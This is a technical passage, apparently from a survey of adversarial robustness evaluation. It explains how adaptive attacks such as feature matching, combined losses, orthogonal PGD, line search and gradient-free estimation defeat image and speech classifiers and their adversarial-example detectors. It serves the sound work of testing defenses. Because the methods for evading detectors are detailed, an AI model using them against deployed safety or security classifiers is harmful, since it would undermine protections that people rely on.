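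Attackers can therefore begin with whatever loss is easiest to write, as Tramèr and colleagues did with EMPIR. If it produces images within the budget that fool the real defense, the defense is broken, even if the loss is flawed. Encoding the defense's decision rule in the loss becomes necessary when the attack fails and someone wants to cite that failure as evidence of robustness. If the averaging loss had left EMPIR at 40 percent accuracy, an evaluator would have had to try a loss based on the vote itself before treating that figure as evidence that the ensemble was robust.

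## Matching the internal features of a benign input

Some decision rules are hard to turn into a loss, for example because they combine several statistics, depend on random noise or include a step with no gradient. An attacker can often get around this by matching the internal features of an input that the defense already accepts. The attacker picks an ordinary image from another class, then perturbs the original image until the network's internal values for the two are nearly the same.

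Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, introduced this tactic, now known as feature matching. Let φₖ(x) be the output of layer k for an image x, and let xₜ be the benign target image. The attack solves

$$\min_{x'}\; \|\phi_k(x') - \phi_k(x_t)\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The target's features are fixed, so the attacker computes them once and then runs PGD to minimize this distance instead of maximizing a loss. Sabour and colleagues tried this on 100 random pairs of ImageNet photographs with a budget of 10/255, matching features at the second-to-last layer of CaffeNet. The network gave the perturbed image the target's class in 95 percent of cases and never gave it the original class, even though the objective doesn't use class labels.

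### Why one match can beat both the classifier and the detector

Suppose a detector computes a statistic s from the output of layer k, so that s(x) = h(φₖ(x)) for some function h. If the features match exactly, then

$$s(x') = h(\phi_k(x')) = h(\phi_k(x_t)) = s(x_t)$$

The detector therefore accepts x′ if it accepts xₜ, whatever h is. For the same reason, the rest of the classifier must give both images the same label. In practice the features match only approximately, so a detector that uses a statistic very sensitive to small differences may still reject x′.

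Matching also stops the attack from overshooting. If a typical dog image has a dog logit of 10 and the attack has already raised a cat image's dog logit to 15, a margin loss will keep raising it, whereas the squared distance will pull it back toward 10.

Sabour and colleagues checked whether the matched features looked natural. On CaffeNet, 71 percent of the perturbed images had the same three nearest neighbours in feature space as their targets. A simple statistical model of the target's neighbourhood also fitted the perturbed images well, but it didn't fit adversarial examples made only to change the label.

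### Choosing the layer

A match at one layer controls only what the network computes from that layer onward. The safest choice is therefore the earliest layer the detector reads, but early layers are much harder to match. Sabour and colleagues measured how much of the original distance between the two images' features remained after the attack:

| Budget | Second convolutional layer | Second-to-last layer |
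|---|---|---|
| 5/255 | 79 percent | 32 percent |
| 10/255 | 66 percent | 12 percent |
| 15/255 | 57 percent | 7 percent |
| 25/255 | 45 percent | 5 percent |

The early layer has 186,624 values and the late one has 4,096, but this difference in size doesn't fully explain why the early layer was harder to match. Another early layer, with only 43,264 values, was just as hard to match as the first.

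The logits are usually the easiest features to start with, because a CIFAR-10 classifier has only ten of them. Matching them is enough if the detector uses nothing else. If the detector uses several layers, the attacker can minimize the sum of the distances at each layer, though reducing one distance then leaves less of the perturbation budget for the others.

### Choosing the target

The target image has to pass the defense. A detector that rejects 5 percent of clean images will also reject a perfect copy of one of those images, so the attacker should first run the candidates through the full defense. Candidates whose features are already close to the original image's are better targets because the attack has less to change. Trying several targets per image helps for the same reason that trying several wrong classes does, and requires one attack run per target.

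*LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) points out that the target can be any feature vector, such as the average for a class, and doesn't have to come from a real image. The average is a good target when the detector measures distance from it. It is riskier against other detectors, because there may be no real image with those exact features.

### The Odds are Odd

The detector that looks for logits that change under random noise comes from Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*. For an image x with predicted class y, it adds random noise δ many times and computes, for every other class i,

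$$\bar\Delta_{y,i}(x) = \mathbb{E}_\delta\big[(z(x+\delta)_i - z(x+\delta)_y) - (z(x)_i - z(x)_y)\big]$$

For each class i, the detector measures how much i gains on the predicted class when noise is added to the input x. It standardizes this gain using clean images and rejects x if the result exceeds a threshold for any class. Roth and colleagues expected noise to partly undo an adversarial perturbation, so the true class would gain on the predicted one. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, their test caught 99.1 percent of PGD's adversarial examples and rejected only 0.2 percent of clean images.

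They also tried an attacker who knows about the test. This attacker ran PGD on a loss averaged over 100 noisy copies of the image, which is EOT applied to the standard objective. The detector still caught 71.4 percent of the resulting adversarial examples. Following the gradient of the test statistic was a less effective attack.

Tramèr and colleagues found the reason by splitting the statistic in two:

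$$\bar\Delta_{y,i}(x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[z(x+\delta)_i - z(x+\delta)_y\big]}_{s_1} + \underbrace{z(x)_y - z(x)_i}_{s_2}$$

The first term, s₁, is large if noise often changes the prediction to class i. The second, s₂, is the predicted class's lead without noise, so it is large if the classifier is overconfident. An attack has to keep the sum small. These made-up numbers show what different attacks do to it, with i as the true class:

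| Image | s₁ | s₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clean image | −9 | 10 | 1 |
| PGD | −25 | 40 | 15 |
| Attack that finds the smallest perturbation | 5 | 0.1 | 5.1 |
| PGD averaged over noise | −32 | 40 | 8 |

PGD produces images that the model assigns to the wrong class with high confidence, which makes s₂ abnormally large. The Carlini-Wagner attack stops at the boundary between classes, so s₂ is tiny, but a little noise pushes the image back across, which makes s₁ large. Averaging PGD over noise improves s₁ but does not prevent the excess confidence.

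A successful adversarial example therefore needs ordinary confidence and ordinary resistance to noise. Tramèr and colleagues started with the confidence. They picked a benign image xₜ from another class and used PGD to minimize

$$\|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

This attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught 17 percent of the adversarial examples. A version of the detector that tests ten kinds of noise caught even fewer, 10 percent, because each test has to be more lenient to keep the total number of false alarms the same. That version also needs thousands of noisy copies to classify one image.

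They then applied EOT to the matching objective, so that the logits would also match under noise:

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta\, \|z(x'+\delta) - z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

Detection fell to 0 percent, below the false-alarm rate on clean images, and the attack still fooled the classifier every time. EOT had failed earlier because it averaged the gradients of the wrong loss.

Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, independently found a very similar attack. Their targets were the average logits of each class, computed separately for clean and noisy images. With thresholds that rejected 5 percent of clean images, the test caught at most 2.2 percent of their adversarial examples. When they only averaged a margin loss over noise, the test caught 49 to 88 percent, depending on the amount of noise.

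Hosseini and colleagues also asked whether a better detector could use the same logits. A small neural network trained on their matched examples caught 62.7 percent of new ones, so the matched logits were still distinguishable from benign ones. This is probably because the logits of real images vary around the class average, while the attack aims every image at that average. But when they added the new detector's loss to the attack, detection fell to 1.7 percent. Retraining the detector against this attack for 25 rounds raised detection only to 2.9 percent.

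They conclude that logits can't be used to detect adversarial examples. But they tested only one detector design on one ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, whose logits an attacker can move almost anywhere, so their experiments support a narrower claim.

### Honeypots and moving away from a signature

An attacker who knows which features a detector rejects can also move away from those instead of toward benign ones. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, proposed a "honeypot" defense that invites this. They train the network with a backdoor, a fixed pattern that makes it misclassify images containing the pattern. Standard attacks then tend to find perturbations that produce similar internal values. The detector compares an image's hidden features h(x) with a signature φ, the average hidden features of images containing the pattern, and rejects the image if

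$$\frac{h(x)\cdot\phi}{\|h(x)\|\,\|\phi\|} > \tau$$

Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, attacked the basic version of the defense with a perturbation limit of 8/255. He measured detection by the AUC, the probability that a random adversarial example gets a higher detector score than a random clean image, which is 0.5 for guessing. The defense's reported AUC was at least 0.97 against earlier attacks. Optimizing a weighted sum of the classification loss and the similarity to the signature reduced it to 0.46. Optimizing one of these at a time reduced it to 0.02, and the detector caught none of the adversarial examples even at a threshold that rejected 10 percent of clean images.

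An AUC of 0.02 also means that nearly all the adversarial examples were less similar to the signature than clean images. A defender could catch them by also rejecting images with unusually low similarity. An attack that matched the features of a benign image would avoid this, because it would aim for an ordinary similarity rather than the lowest possible one.

Carlini notes that an attacker who doesn't know the signature can estimate it by averaging the hidden features of many standard adversarial examples, since the defense works only if those examples resemble the signature.

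Shan and colleagues responded by adding randomness and more layers, and Carlini didn't test the new version. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) later attacked a honeypot detector that leaves a random sample of neurons out of the comparison. The defense's designers confirmed that the adversarial examples evaded it.

### Robust models and tight budgets

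Feature matching works much less well on adversarially trained networks. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) tried to perturb an image so that its features in the second-to-last layer matched those of a target image. On an ordinary network, they consistently got close while staying near the original image. On an adversarially trained one, they got close only when the L2 budget was much larger than the one used in training, and when they removed the limit, the perturbed image came to look like the target.

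Tramèr and colleagues therefore think logit matching would probably fail against the noise test combined with an adversarially trained classifier. They leave open how well that combination would resist a better attack.

Failing to match the features is weak evidence that the defense is robust. The attacker only needs an image that the classifier gets wrong and the detector accepts, but an exact match requires thousands of internal values to agree, many of which may not affect either decision. If matching fails, the attacker can try a later layer, match only the values the detector uses, or go back to a loss based on the detector's score.

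When Sabour and colleagues attacked a network retrained to recognize photographic styles, matching the second-to-last layer often failed, but moving to a later layer and matching the class scores worked. They also had trouble with some low-resolution images and handwritten characters, where they had to allow perturbations large enough to leave visible traces of the target.

In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) use feature matching to train a detector. They train a copy of the classifier to recover the correct label from adversarial examples. An extra term in the training attack makes those examples' activations resemble the typical activations of the target class. At test time, the defense rejects an image if the trained copy assigns too low a probability to the classifier's predicted label.

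When an attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 targeted both the classifier and this detector, about 57 percent of the adversarial examples that fooled the classifier also got past the detector. With an L2 budget of 3.0, which allows much larger changes, 96 percent did. Vashagh and Razavi-Far found that most of the benefit came from training against an attack on the detector. The feature-matching term mainly improved clean accuracy.

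### Detectors that look elsewhere

Matching features inside the classifier doesn't control anything that a detector computes from the raw image. *FeatureLens* (2025) describes a detector based on 51 image statistics, such as frequencies, edges and textures. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) uses CLIP, a separate network that represents images and text in the same way. An attacker could try to match a benign image's CLIP features too, but would have to do so within the same budget.

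Matching only a late layer can make an image easier to detect. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa et al., 2025) trains small networks to reconstruct a classifier's earlier features from its final ones, and treats large errors as a sign of an attack. If an attacker makes a cat image's final features match a dog's, the reconstruction will resemble the dog's earlier features, while the actual earlier features may still resemble the cat's. The attacker would have to match the earlier layers as well, or include the reconstruction error in the loss.

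Recent evaluations often use the second approach. Yun and colleagues penalize their detector's score in their adaptive attacks. *GraphRectify* (2026), which transfers feature-based detectors between networks, reports attacks on the classifier and detector together.

A poor choice of target for matching can make a detector look stronger than it is. *From Pixels to Trajectory* (2025) tests a detector called TRAIT, which compares an input's "trajectory" across a set of models with those of benign inputs. Its adaptive attack keeps the trajectory close to that of the same image before the perturbation. The models classify that image correctly, so the attack has to imitate correct behaviour while causing an error. Few attempts succeeded, and TRAIT still caught about 95 percent of those that did. A benign image from the wrong class would have been a fairer target, because resembling it helps the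 attack both cause an error and evade detection.

The original class is the right target when the attacker wants to keep the label. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies images changed so heavily that people no longer recognize them, but the classifier still gives them the same label. Some detectors catch these images by measuring how far their features are from the class averages. Penalizing that distance in one layer reduced detection to zero for two of these detectors, and penalizing it in two layers reduced it to zero for all of them that were tested.

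One of these detectors at first seemed to resist the attack because it flagged every adversarial image. But its threshold came from the same images used to fit the detector, and it also flagged 77 percent of new clean images.

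## Combining objectives when a defense has several parts

An attacker who faces a classifier and a detector needs one image that fools both. Matching the features of a benign image can do this with a single objective, but it may need a larger perturbation than the attacker is allowed, and it gives no control over the output of a detector that works on the raw pixels. In either case, the attacker has to pursue two objectives at once.

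Fooling a classifier and a detector together is harder than an ordinary attack. PGD optimizes for a wrong label subject to a perturbation budget, which is easy to enforce because the projection only has to clip pixel values. There is no similarly simple projection onto the nearest image that the detector accepts.

Tramèr and colleagues advise against adding loss terms unless the attack needs them. Athalye and colleagues, for example, beat the LID detector without using any knowledge of it. If a simple attack fails, there are five main options:

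| Method | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of the losses | Quick to write | The right weight can change during the attack |
| One merged function | An existing attack can run on it unchanged | The two outputs may have very different scales |
| Stages | Each stage can have its own settings | A later stage can undo an earlier one |
| Projected gradients | No weight to tune | Little gradient may be left if the objectives conflict |
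| Direct search | No gradient through the detector | It covers only a small set of images |

### Weighted sums

The usual choice is to maximize

$$L_{\text{class}}(x') + \lambda\, L_{\text{det}}(x')$$

where each loss rises as the attack gets closer to fooling that part of the defense, and λ is the weight on the detector.

Suppose that at some step the gradient is (1, 0) for the classifier's loss and (−0.8, 0.6) for the detector's. A small step changes each loss in proportion to the dot product of the step and that loss's gradient:

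| Step | Direction | Classifier's loss | Detector's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | (1, 0) | +1 | −0.8 |
| Detector only | (−0.8, 0.6) | −0.8 | +1 |
| Equal weights | (0.2, 0.6) | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Detector weighted tenfold | (−7, 6) | −7 | +9.2 |
| Detector, minus its component along the classifier's gradient | (0, 0.6) | 0 | +0.36 |

Weighting the two losses equally raises both, but giving the detector's loss ten times the weight lowers the classifier's loss. In this example, both losses rise for any λ between 0.8 and 1.25, where λ is the weight on the detector's loss relative to the classifier's. If the classifier's gradient later becomes ten times as large, λ must be between 8 and 12.5, so no fixed weight works at both points.

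Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues describe this problem in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*. Even if an attacker knew which weight suited the finished adversarial example, that weight might be wrong at the start of the attack. They call the typical result "perturbation waste", where the image satisfies one condition by a wide margin but still fails the other. For example, an attack might push a detector's score far below its threshold while the classifier still gives the correct label.

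Taking the sign of the gradient, as L∞ PGD does, can also undo the effect of a well-chosen weight. For example, it turns the equal-weight direction (0.2, 0.6) into (1, 1), which raises the classifier's loss by 1 but lowers the detector's by 0.2. Evaluators should therefore record both losses at every step, not only their sum.

### Merging the classifier and the detector

Some defenses already combine the classifier and detector in one network. The detector by Grosse and colleagues, one of ten in Carlini and Wagner's 2017 study, retrains the classifier with an additional class for adversarial examples. An attacker can run a standard targeted attack on this network, because an image that gets the target label can't also be labeled adversarial.

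Gong and colleagues instead trained a separate network to tell adversarial images from natural ones. Its output D(x) is positive if it judges the image adversarial. To attack it, Carlini and Wagner built a single classifier G out of the two networks. G keeps the original logits z for the N ordinary classes and needs one more logit that is the highest exactly when D(x) is positive. They multiplied the highest ordinary logit by a factor that exceeds 1 in exactly that case:

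$$G(x)_i = \begin{cases} z(x)_i & \text{for } i \le N \\ (D(x)+1)\cdot \max_j z(x)_j & \text{for } i = N+1 \end{cases}$$

If the highest ordinary logit is 8 and D(x) is 0.25, the additional class has a logit of 10 and becomes the prediction. If D(x) is −0.25, its logit is 6, and the classifier's prediction is unchanged. This assumes the highest logit is positive, since multiplying a negative number by a factor above 1 lowers it. Adding D(x) to the highest logit instead would avoid that problem.

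Any image that G assigns to the target class fools both networks, so the Carlini-Wagner attack can run on G without changes. The margin loss on G compares the target class's score with the highest score among the other classes, including the adversarial class. The attack therefore works on whichever network is further from being fooled, and there is no λ to tune.

A single constant c has to work throughout the search, so Carlini and Wagner designed G to be mostly linear and therefore used the detector's logit rather than its probability. Their original attack uses logits for the same reason.

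Against an attacker who didn't know about them, both detectors had caught at least 98 percent of adversarial digits. The attacks on the complete defenses succeeded every time, with only slightly larger average L2 perturbations than on an undefended network. Carlini and Wagner also used G against a detector by Metzen and colleagues that reads the classifier's inner layers:

| Detector | Dataset | Undefended | Defended |
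|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse | Digits | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Gong | Digits | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Metzen | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |

The same construction failed against the detector that switches off parts of the network at random. That detector measures how much the predicted probabilities vary between runs, and because it uses probabilities, the scale of its output varied too much for any single value of c to work. The loss that worked dropped the detector term and added up the margin losses of several copies of the network, each with different parts switched off. If every copy gives the target label, there is little disagreement for the detector to measure. The attack still needed an average perturbation of 3.68 on digits, compared with 2.05 without the defense.

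### Working in stages

An attacker can also fool the classifier first and then evade the detector. Carlini and Wagner did this against a detector that uses kernel density estimation. The detector compares an image's final hidden features with those of training images from the predicted class, and rejects the image if the estimated density K(x) is too low.

The first stage was the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack. The second started from the resulting image and added the term

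$$\ell_2(x') = \max\big(-\log K(x') - m,\; 0\big)$$

where m is the median of −log K over the training images. The term is zero once the image looks more typical than half of the training images, so the attack doesn't waste perturbation on making it more typical still. The second stage also kept the classification loss, which discouraged it from satisfying the detector by restoring the correct label. Splitting the attack allowed a different constant c in each stage.

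The attack worked on handwritten digits, but the average perturbation rose from 2.05 to 3.81, which is large enough for people to start noticing. On CIFAR-10, a second stage was hardly necessary because in 80 percent of cases the adversarial example from the standard attack already had a higher density than the original image.

Tramèr and colleagues' loss for the asymmetrically trained detectors also works in stages. It returns to the first stage whenever the target class's lead gets too small, so later steps can't permanently undo the misclassification.

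### Selective and orthogonal gradient steps

Bryniarski and colleagues turned this switching into a general method with two versions. One, Selective PGD, follows the classifier's gradient at each step where the classifier doesn't yet output the target class, and the detector's gradient at every other step. The attack therefore takes no steps to change the label while it is already the target class, and the relative size of the two gradients no longer matters.

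The steps can still undo each other. With the gradients from the example above, each step for one part loses 0.8 on the other, so a pair of steps gains only 0.2 on each. Orthogonal PGD reduces this loss by removing the conflicting component. When it is the detector's turn, the step is

$$g_{\text{det}} - \frac{g_{\text{det}}\cdot g_{\text{class}}}{\|g_{\text{class}}\|^2}\, g_{\text{class}}$$

which is (0, 0.6) in the example. When it is the classifier's turn, the roles are reversed. The other loss stays the same only for small steps, because the gradients change as the image moves.

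Anyone implementing the method should check the projection, because the formula that Bryniarski and colleagues print, read in standard notation, projects the wrong gradient. Their text makes clear that the step should be orthogonal to the other part's gradient. Taken literally, the formula would give (−1.44, 1.08) in the example, which is the detector's gradient made 1.8 times longer. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024), a paper on adversarially training detectors, repeats the formula.

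Bryniarski and colleagues tested orthogonal PGD on four detectors, and selective PGD on all of them except the steganalysis detector. One of the four was the honeypot defense. The other three work as follows:

- Dense Layer Analysis trains a second network on the classifier's hidden activations.
- The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector compares the classifier with a second one that sees a transformed version of the image.
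- The steganalysis detector looks for unusual differences between neighbouring pixels.

The table shows the percentage of attacks that reached a randomly chosen target class without being detected. The L∞ budget was 0.01, and each detector rejected 5 percent of clean images.

| Detector | Original evaluation | Selective PGD | Orthogonal PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2 | 99.8 | 100 |
| Dense Layer Analysis | At most 13 | 83.0 | 37.4 |
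| Sensitivity Inconsistency | At most 9 | 91.1 | 93.1 |
| Steganalysis | 3 | Not run | 98.8 |

At the more common budget of 0.031, every attack tested succeeded at least 99.6 percent of the time. The steganalysis result is for a reimplementation that replaced the original ensemble of classifiers with a small neural network.

Neither version is always better. Selective PGD did more than twice as well as orthogonal PGD against Dense Layer Analysis, possibly because the projection removes almost all of a gradient when the other points in nearly the opposite direction. But against the honeypot defense, with the detectors set to reject half of all clean images, orthogonal PGD succeeded 93 percent of the time and selective PGD about 51 percent. Both take little compute once an evaluator has the two gradients, so it makes sense to try both.

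These results don't measure how much either method improves on a well-tuned weighted sum, because the original evaluations used other attacks. Carlini's earlier attack on the basic honeypot defense is closer to a direct comparison. In that case, optimizing one objective at a time evaded the detector far better than optimizing a weighted sum.

### Conflicting targets in an audio defense

Sometimes the objectives conflict because of the attacker's goal, and better weights or projections won't fix that. Tramèr and colleagues ran into this problem with a speech recognition defense based on temporal dependency, the only defense of the thirteen they attacked that didn't protect an image classifier.

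The defense transcribes a whole recording, then only its first part, such as the first half. On a normal recording, the second transcript should match the beginning of the first. If they differ too much, the defense rejects the recording. The version hardest to attack picks the length of the first part at random, between 20 and 80 percent of the recording.

The defense's proposers had tried an attack that looked nearly right. It minimized

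$$\|\delta\|_2 + \lambda\,\big(L(f(x'), t) + L(f(x'_{\text{pre}}), t_{\text{pre}})\big)$$

where t is the phrase the attacker wants, x′ₚᵣₑ is the first part of the recording, and tₚᵣₑ is the beginning of the phrase. Even with no limit on the perturbation, this attack didn't always fool the detector. That pointed to a fault in the attack, since an attacker with no limit can eventually replace the recording altogether. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that a single weight λ controlled both transcription losses, where they would have expected two. They also suspected a bug in the complicated attack code, but the proposers hadn't released it, so they couldn't check.

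They rebuilt the attack with the single weight, planning to add a second only if necessary, and one was enough. The choice of target for the first part did matter. The detector compares the first part's transcript with the beginning of the full transcript, but using the current full transcript as the target can make the two losses conflict. If the attacker wants "call my sister" and the full transcript is currently "all my system", the loss on the first part would push toward "all my" while the loss on the full recording pushes toward "call my".

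Tramèr and colleagues instead used the beginning of the final phrase, cut to the length of the first part's current transcript. This gave both losses the same target words from the first step. To handle the random length, they required the attack to work at 25, 50 and 75 percent of the recording simultaneously, and found that it also worked at lengths in between.

The attack produced the chosen phrase and fooled the detector every time. The median L∞ perturbation was 46, on a scale with 65,536 levels, compared with 41 for the undefended system. The perturbation size was reported because success rates mean little when an attack has no limit on it.

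### Searching along a line

For some defenses, no combination of losses is easy to optimize. One example is Turning a Weakness into a Strength, the detector that combines a noise test with a limit on gradient steps. Its proposers attacked it with a sum of four terms:

1. The first makes the classifier give the wrong label.
2. The second keeps the probabilities steady under noise.
3. The third makes the label easy to change with one gradient step toward another class.
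4. The fourth does the same for a step based on the target class.

Only the first term had an adjustable weight. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that this term dominated the sum and that the others hardly affected the final image. The third and fourth terms also contain a gradient step, for which BPDA was poorly suited.

Tramèr and colleagues dropped the combined loss. They ran 100 steps of ordinary PGD to get a confident adversarial example x′, then looked at the images on the line between it and the original x:

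$$x_\alpha = \alpha x' + (1-\alpha)\,x$$

The image usually fails the step count at α = 1 and the noise test close to the boundary between classes, so the attack needed a value of α in between.

First they tried 1,000 values of α for each image. This took several minutes per image because the detector runs its own gradient attack on everything it checks. It also missed some solutions, since the right α was sometimes below 0.0001. A binary search is faster and finer. It tests the midpoint of the current range and then moves as follows:

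- If the image still gets the correct label or fails the noise test, the search moves toward x′.
- If it fails only the step count, the search moves toward x.
- If it gets a wrong label and passes both tests, the attack has succeeded.
- If it fails both tests, the attacker generates a new x′ and starts again.

(The paper's own description of the search swaps the two directions.) Fourteen halvings are enough to get below 0.0001.

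This search defeated the defense completely on CIFAR-10 and reduced accuracy on ImageNet to below 1 percent, with no detections on either dataset. Each failure was also easy to diagnose. When the grid of 1,000 values missed a solution, a finer grid showed why, whereas a failed attack with four loss terms could have had many causes.

The missing sign function in the defense's code also affected the detector's step count. With the sign, each step moves the image a fixed distance, so the number of steps roughly measures the distance to the boundary. Without it, steps get shorter as the gradient shrinks, so the count also depends heavily on the classifier's confidence. The defense's creators said they had intended this, but Tramèr and colleagues think the detector would probably have been stronger with the standard version.

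### Extra loss terms in recent evaluations

Weighted sums are still common in newer work, including evaluations of defenses against adversarial patches. A patch changes one region of an image by any amount, instead of changing every pixel slightly. Someone might wear a printed patch to keep a person-detection network from finding them. Evaluators measure these networks by average precision (AP), which is higher when the network finds people more reliably.

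Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared eleven patch defenses in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. One defense, LGS, smooths regions where pixel values change abruptly, and an attack bypassed it by adding a term to its objective that rewards smooth patches. The same approach failed against Jedi, which detects regions with irregular pixel values, and Zmask, which detects unusually strong internal activations. Suppressing either property also weakened the patch. Zheng and colleagues conclude that defenses based on universal properties of patches are relatively robust.

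Too heavy a weight on the extra term would produce the same pattern, so before accepting this explanation, an evaluator would have to vary the weight or switch the term off once the patch is below the defense's threshold. Adaptive attacks had little effect on another defense, PAD, which the paper attributes to a complex model whose gradients are hard to optimize. The result may therefore reflect gradient masking instead of robustness.

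Other results for Jedi are less favorable. In *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) attacked it using BPDA with the identity function and no extra term. AP with Jedi was 64.4 percent against one kind of patch, but only 27.4 percent against patches on T-shirts and less than 3 percent against patterns covering a person's clothes.

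Their own defense uses wavelets, which measure how strongly an image varies at different scales, and blurs any region where the variation exceeds a threshold. They tried three adaptive attacks on it, with these results in percent AP:

| Attack | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient through the full defense | 71.7 | 90.0 |
| The same, plus a penalty on wavelet strength | 71.9 | 88.0 |
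| Patch limited to a narrow range of pixel values | 58.8 | 92.7 |

The third attack turns the second objective into a constraint. If a patch's pixel values differ by no more than the threshold, the variation inside the patch can't trigger the blurring, so the attacker needs no extra loss term. This attack worked best against the ordinary network but worst against the adversarially trained one, which resists low-contrast changes well. So the best way to combine objectives can change when a defender replaces a different part of the system.

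The 88.0 percent figure probably overstates the full defense's robustness. Wei Zhang and colleagues fixed the penalty's weight at 1, and the penalty keeps pushing wavelet strength down even where it is already below the threshold. The range limit is also stricter than necessary, because a patch with more contrast but gradual transitions could avoid the blurring too. A penalty that stops at the threshold, like the one in the kernel density attack, would not push wavelet strength lower than needed and would allow such patches.

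Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense*, report what happens when an attacker does vary the weight. Their defense, REAL, relies on the observation that standard attacks produce confident wrong answers. Confident predictions have low entropy, a measure of uncertainty. REAL adjusts each suspicious image first to raise the entropy of the prediction and then to lower it, hoping to end at the correct class. It also minimizes an auxiliary loss, for instance one that measures whether the prediction stays the same when the image is rotated. The adaptive attack maximizes

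$$L_{\text{cls}} - L_{\text{aux}} + \sigma L_{\text{ent}}$$

where the terms are the classification loss, the auxiliary loss and the entropy. Increasing σ from zero first made the attack stronger. Beyond a certain point it made the attack weaker, because the entropy term dominated and its gradient no longer agreed with the classifier's.

Lina Ma and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness, since the attack works well only with particular settings. But an attacker with full access can try many values of σ on each image and keep the best result. An overweighted term would cause the same decline at high σ against almost any defense, as in the example where a tenfold weight reversed the classifier's progress.

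They also tried an attack without the entropy term. It used BPDA and averaged the gradients from the intermediate images that the defense produces while adjusting its input. On CIFAR-10, this attack reduced the accuracy of the method that REAL builds on to 3.6 percent with one network. Adding REAL raised accuracy by about 15 points, compared with the 58.3 percent that the two methods together had kept under the strongest standard attack.

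## Attacking without gradients

Sometimes an attacker has a sound loss but can't follow its gradient. The defense may contain a step with no gradient and no good differentiable substitute, or the computed gradient may be wrong or accurate only over distances much smaller than a PGD step. The attacker can then run the defense on slightly different images and compare the results.

Each run of the model is a query. Score-based attacks use the model's scores, while decision-based attacks use only its final label. Researchers developed most of these attacks for attackers who can reach a model only through an online service. An evaluator who has the code can use them too, with the number of queries limited only by computing time.

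In 2018, Uesato and colleagues made an early case for gradient-free attacks in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, using them to lower the accuracy of several then-recent defenses to near zero. They also argued that a defense developed against a weak attack may only hide adversarial examples from that attack.

| Method | What it reads | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Finite differences | Scores | Two per pixel value for each gradient |
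| NES and SPSA | Scores | Two per random direction |
| Square Attack | Scores | One per proposed change |
| Boundary Attack | Label | About one per proposed change |
| HopSkipJump | Label | One per random direction, plus a binary search |

### Finite differences

The most direct method changes one pixel value at a time and measures the effect on the loss:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x + h e_i) - L(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

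Here eᵢ is an image that is 1 at value i and 0 elsewhere, and h is the probing distance. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so estimating one gradient takes 6,144 queries, and 100 PGD steps take over 600,000.

The choice of h matters most when the output moves in steps. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a network that rounds its logits very finely. Its gradient is zero or undefined everywhere, but finite differences still work. Suppose the two-pixel classifier from earlier rounds its logits to two decimals. At (0.50, 0.40), B's logit is 2.20, and it rises by 4 for each unit of the first pixel. Probing that pixel gives these estimates of the slope:

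| h | True logits at −h and +h | Rounded logits | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.196 and 2.204 | 2.20 and 2.20 | 0 |
| 0.002 | 2.192 and 2.208 | 2.19 and 2.21 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 2.16 and 2.24 | 2.16 and 2.24 | 4 |

If q is the rounding step, each rounded logit is off by at most q/2, so the slope is off by at most q/(2h). The probes therefore have to be far enough apart for the logit to change by more than q. If the defense rounds the pixels instead, the probes have to be farther apart than the rounding step. But h can't be too large, because on a real network the slope over a long distance may be a poor guide to the best next step.

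An evaluator with the code would first try deleting the rounding or using BPDA, since both take far less computation.

### Random directions

Natural evolution strategies (NES) and simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) change all the pixels at once. In their two-sided form, both estimate the gradient from m random directions u:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{L(x+hu_j)-L(x-hu_j)}{2h}\,u_j$$

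NES draws each entry of u from a normal distribution, and SPSA usually sets each entry to +1 or −1 at random. On the two-pixel classifier without rounding, let the loss be B's logit minus A's, whose gradient is (4, −6). Along u = (1, 1) the loss changes at a rate of −2, and multiplying u by this rate adds (−2, −2) to the estimate. Along u = (1, −1) the rate is 10, which adds (10, −10). The average of the two is (4, −6), which equals the gradient, but an estimate from the first direction alone would have moved the first pixel the wrong way.

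With 3,072 values and only 30 directions, the estimate is very noisy. If the loss is roughly linear near the input, the estimate's cosine similarity with the true gradient is about 0.1. The attack can still succeed because the errors in different steps partly cancel. In *Random Logit Scaling*, Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) ran NES with 30 samples per step on an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, at an L∞ budget of 0.05. The attack fooled the classifier on 99.5 percent of images, and successful attacks took 347 queries on average, far fewer than finite differences need for a single gradient.

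The random directions also help on a jagged loss. With normally distributed directions, the estimate is on average the gradient of a smoothed loss,

$$L_h(x) = \mathbb{E}_u\big[L(x+hu)\big]$$

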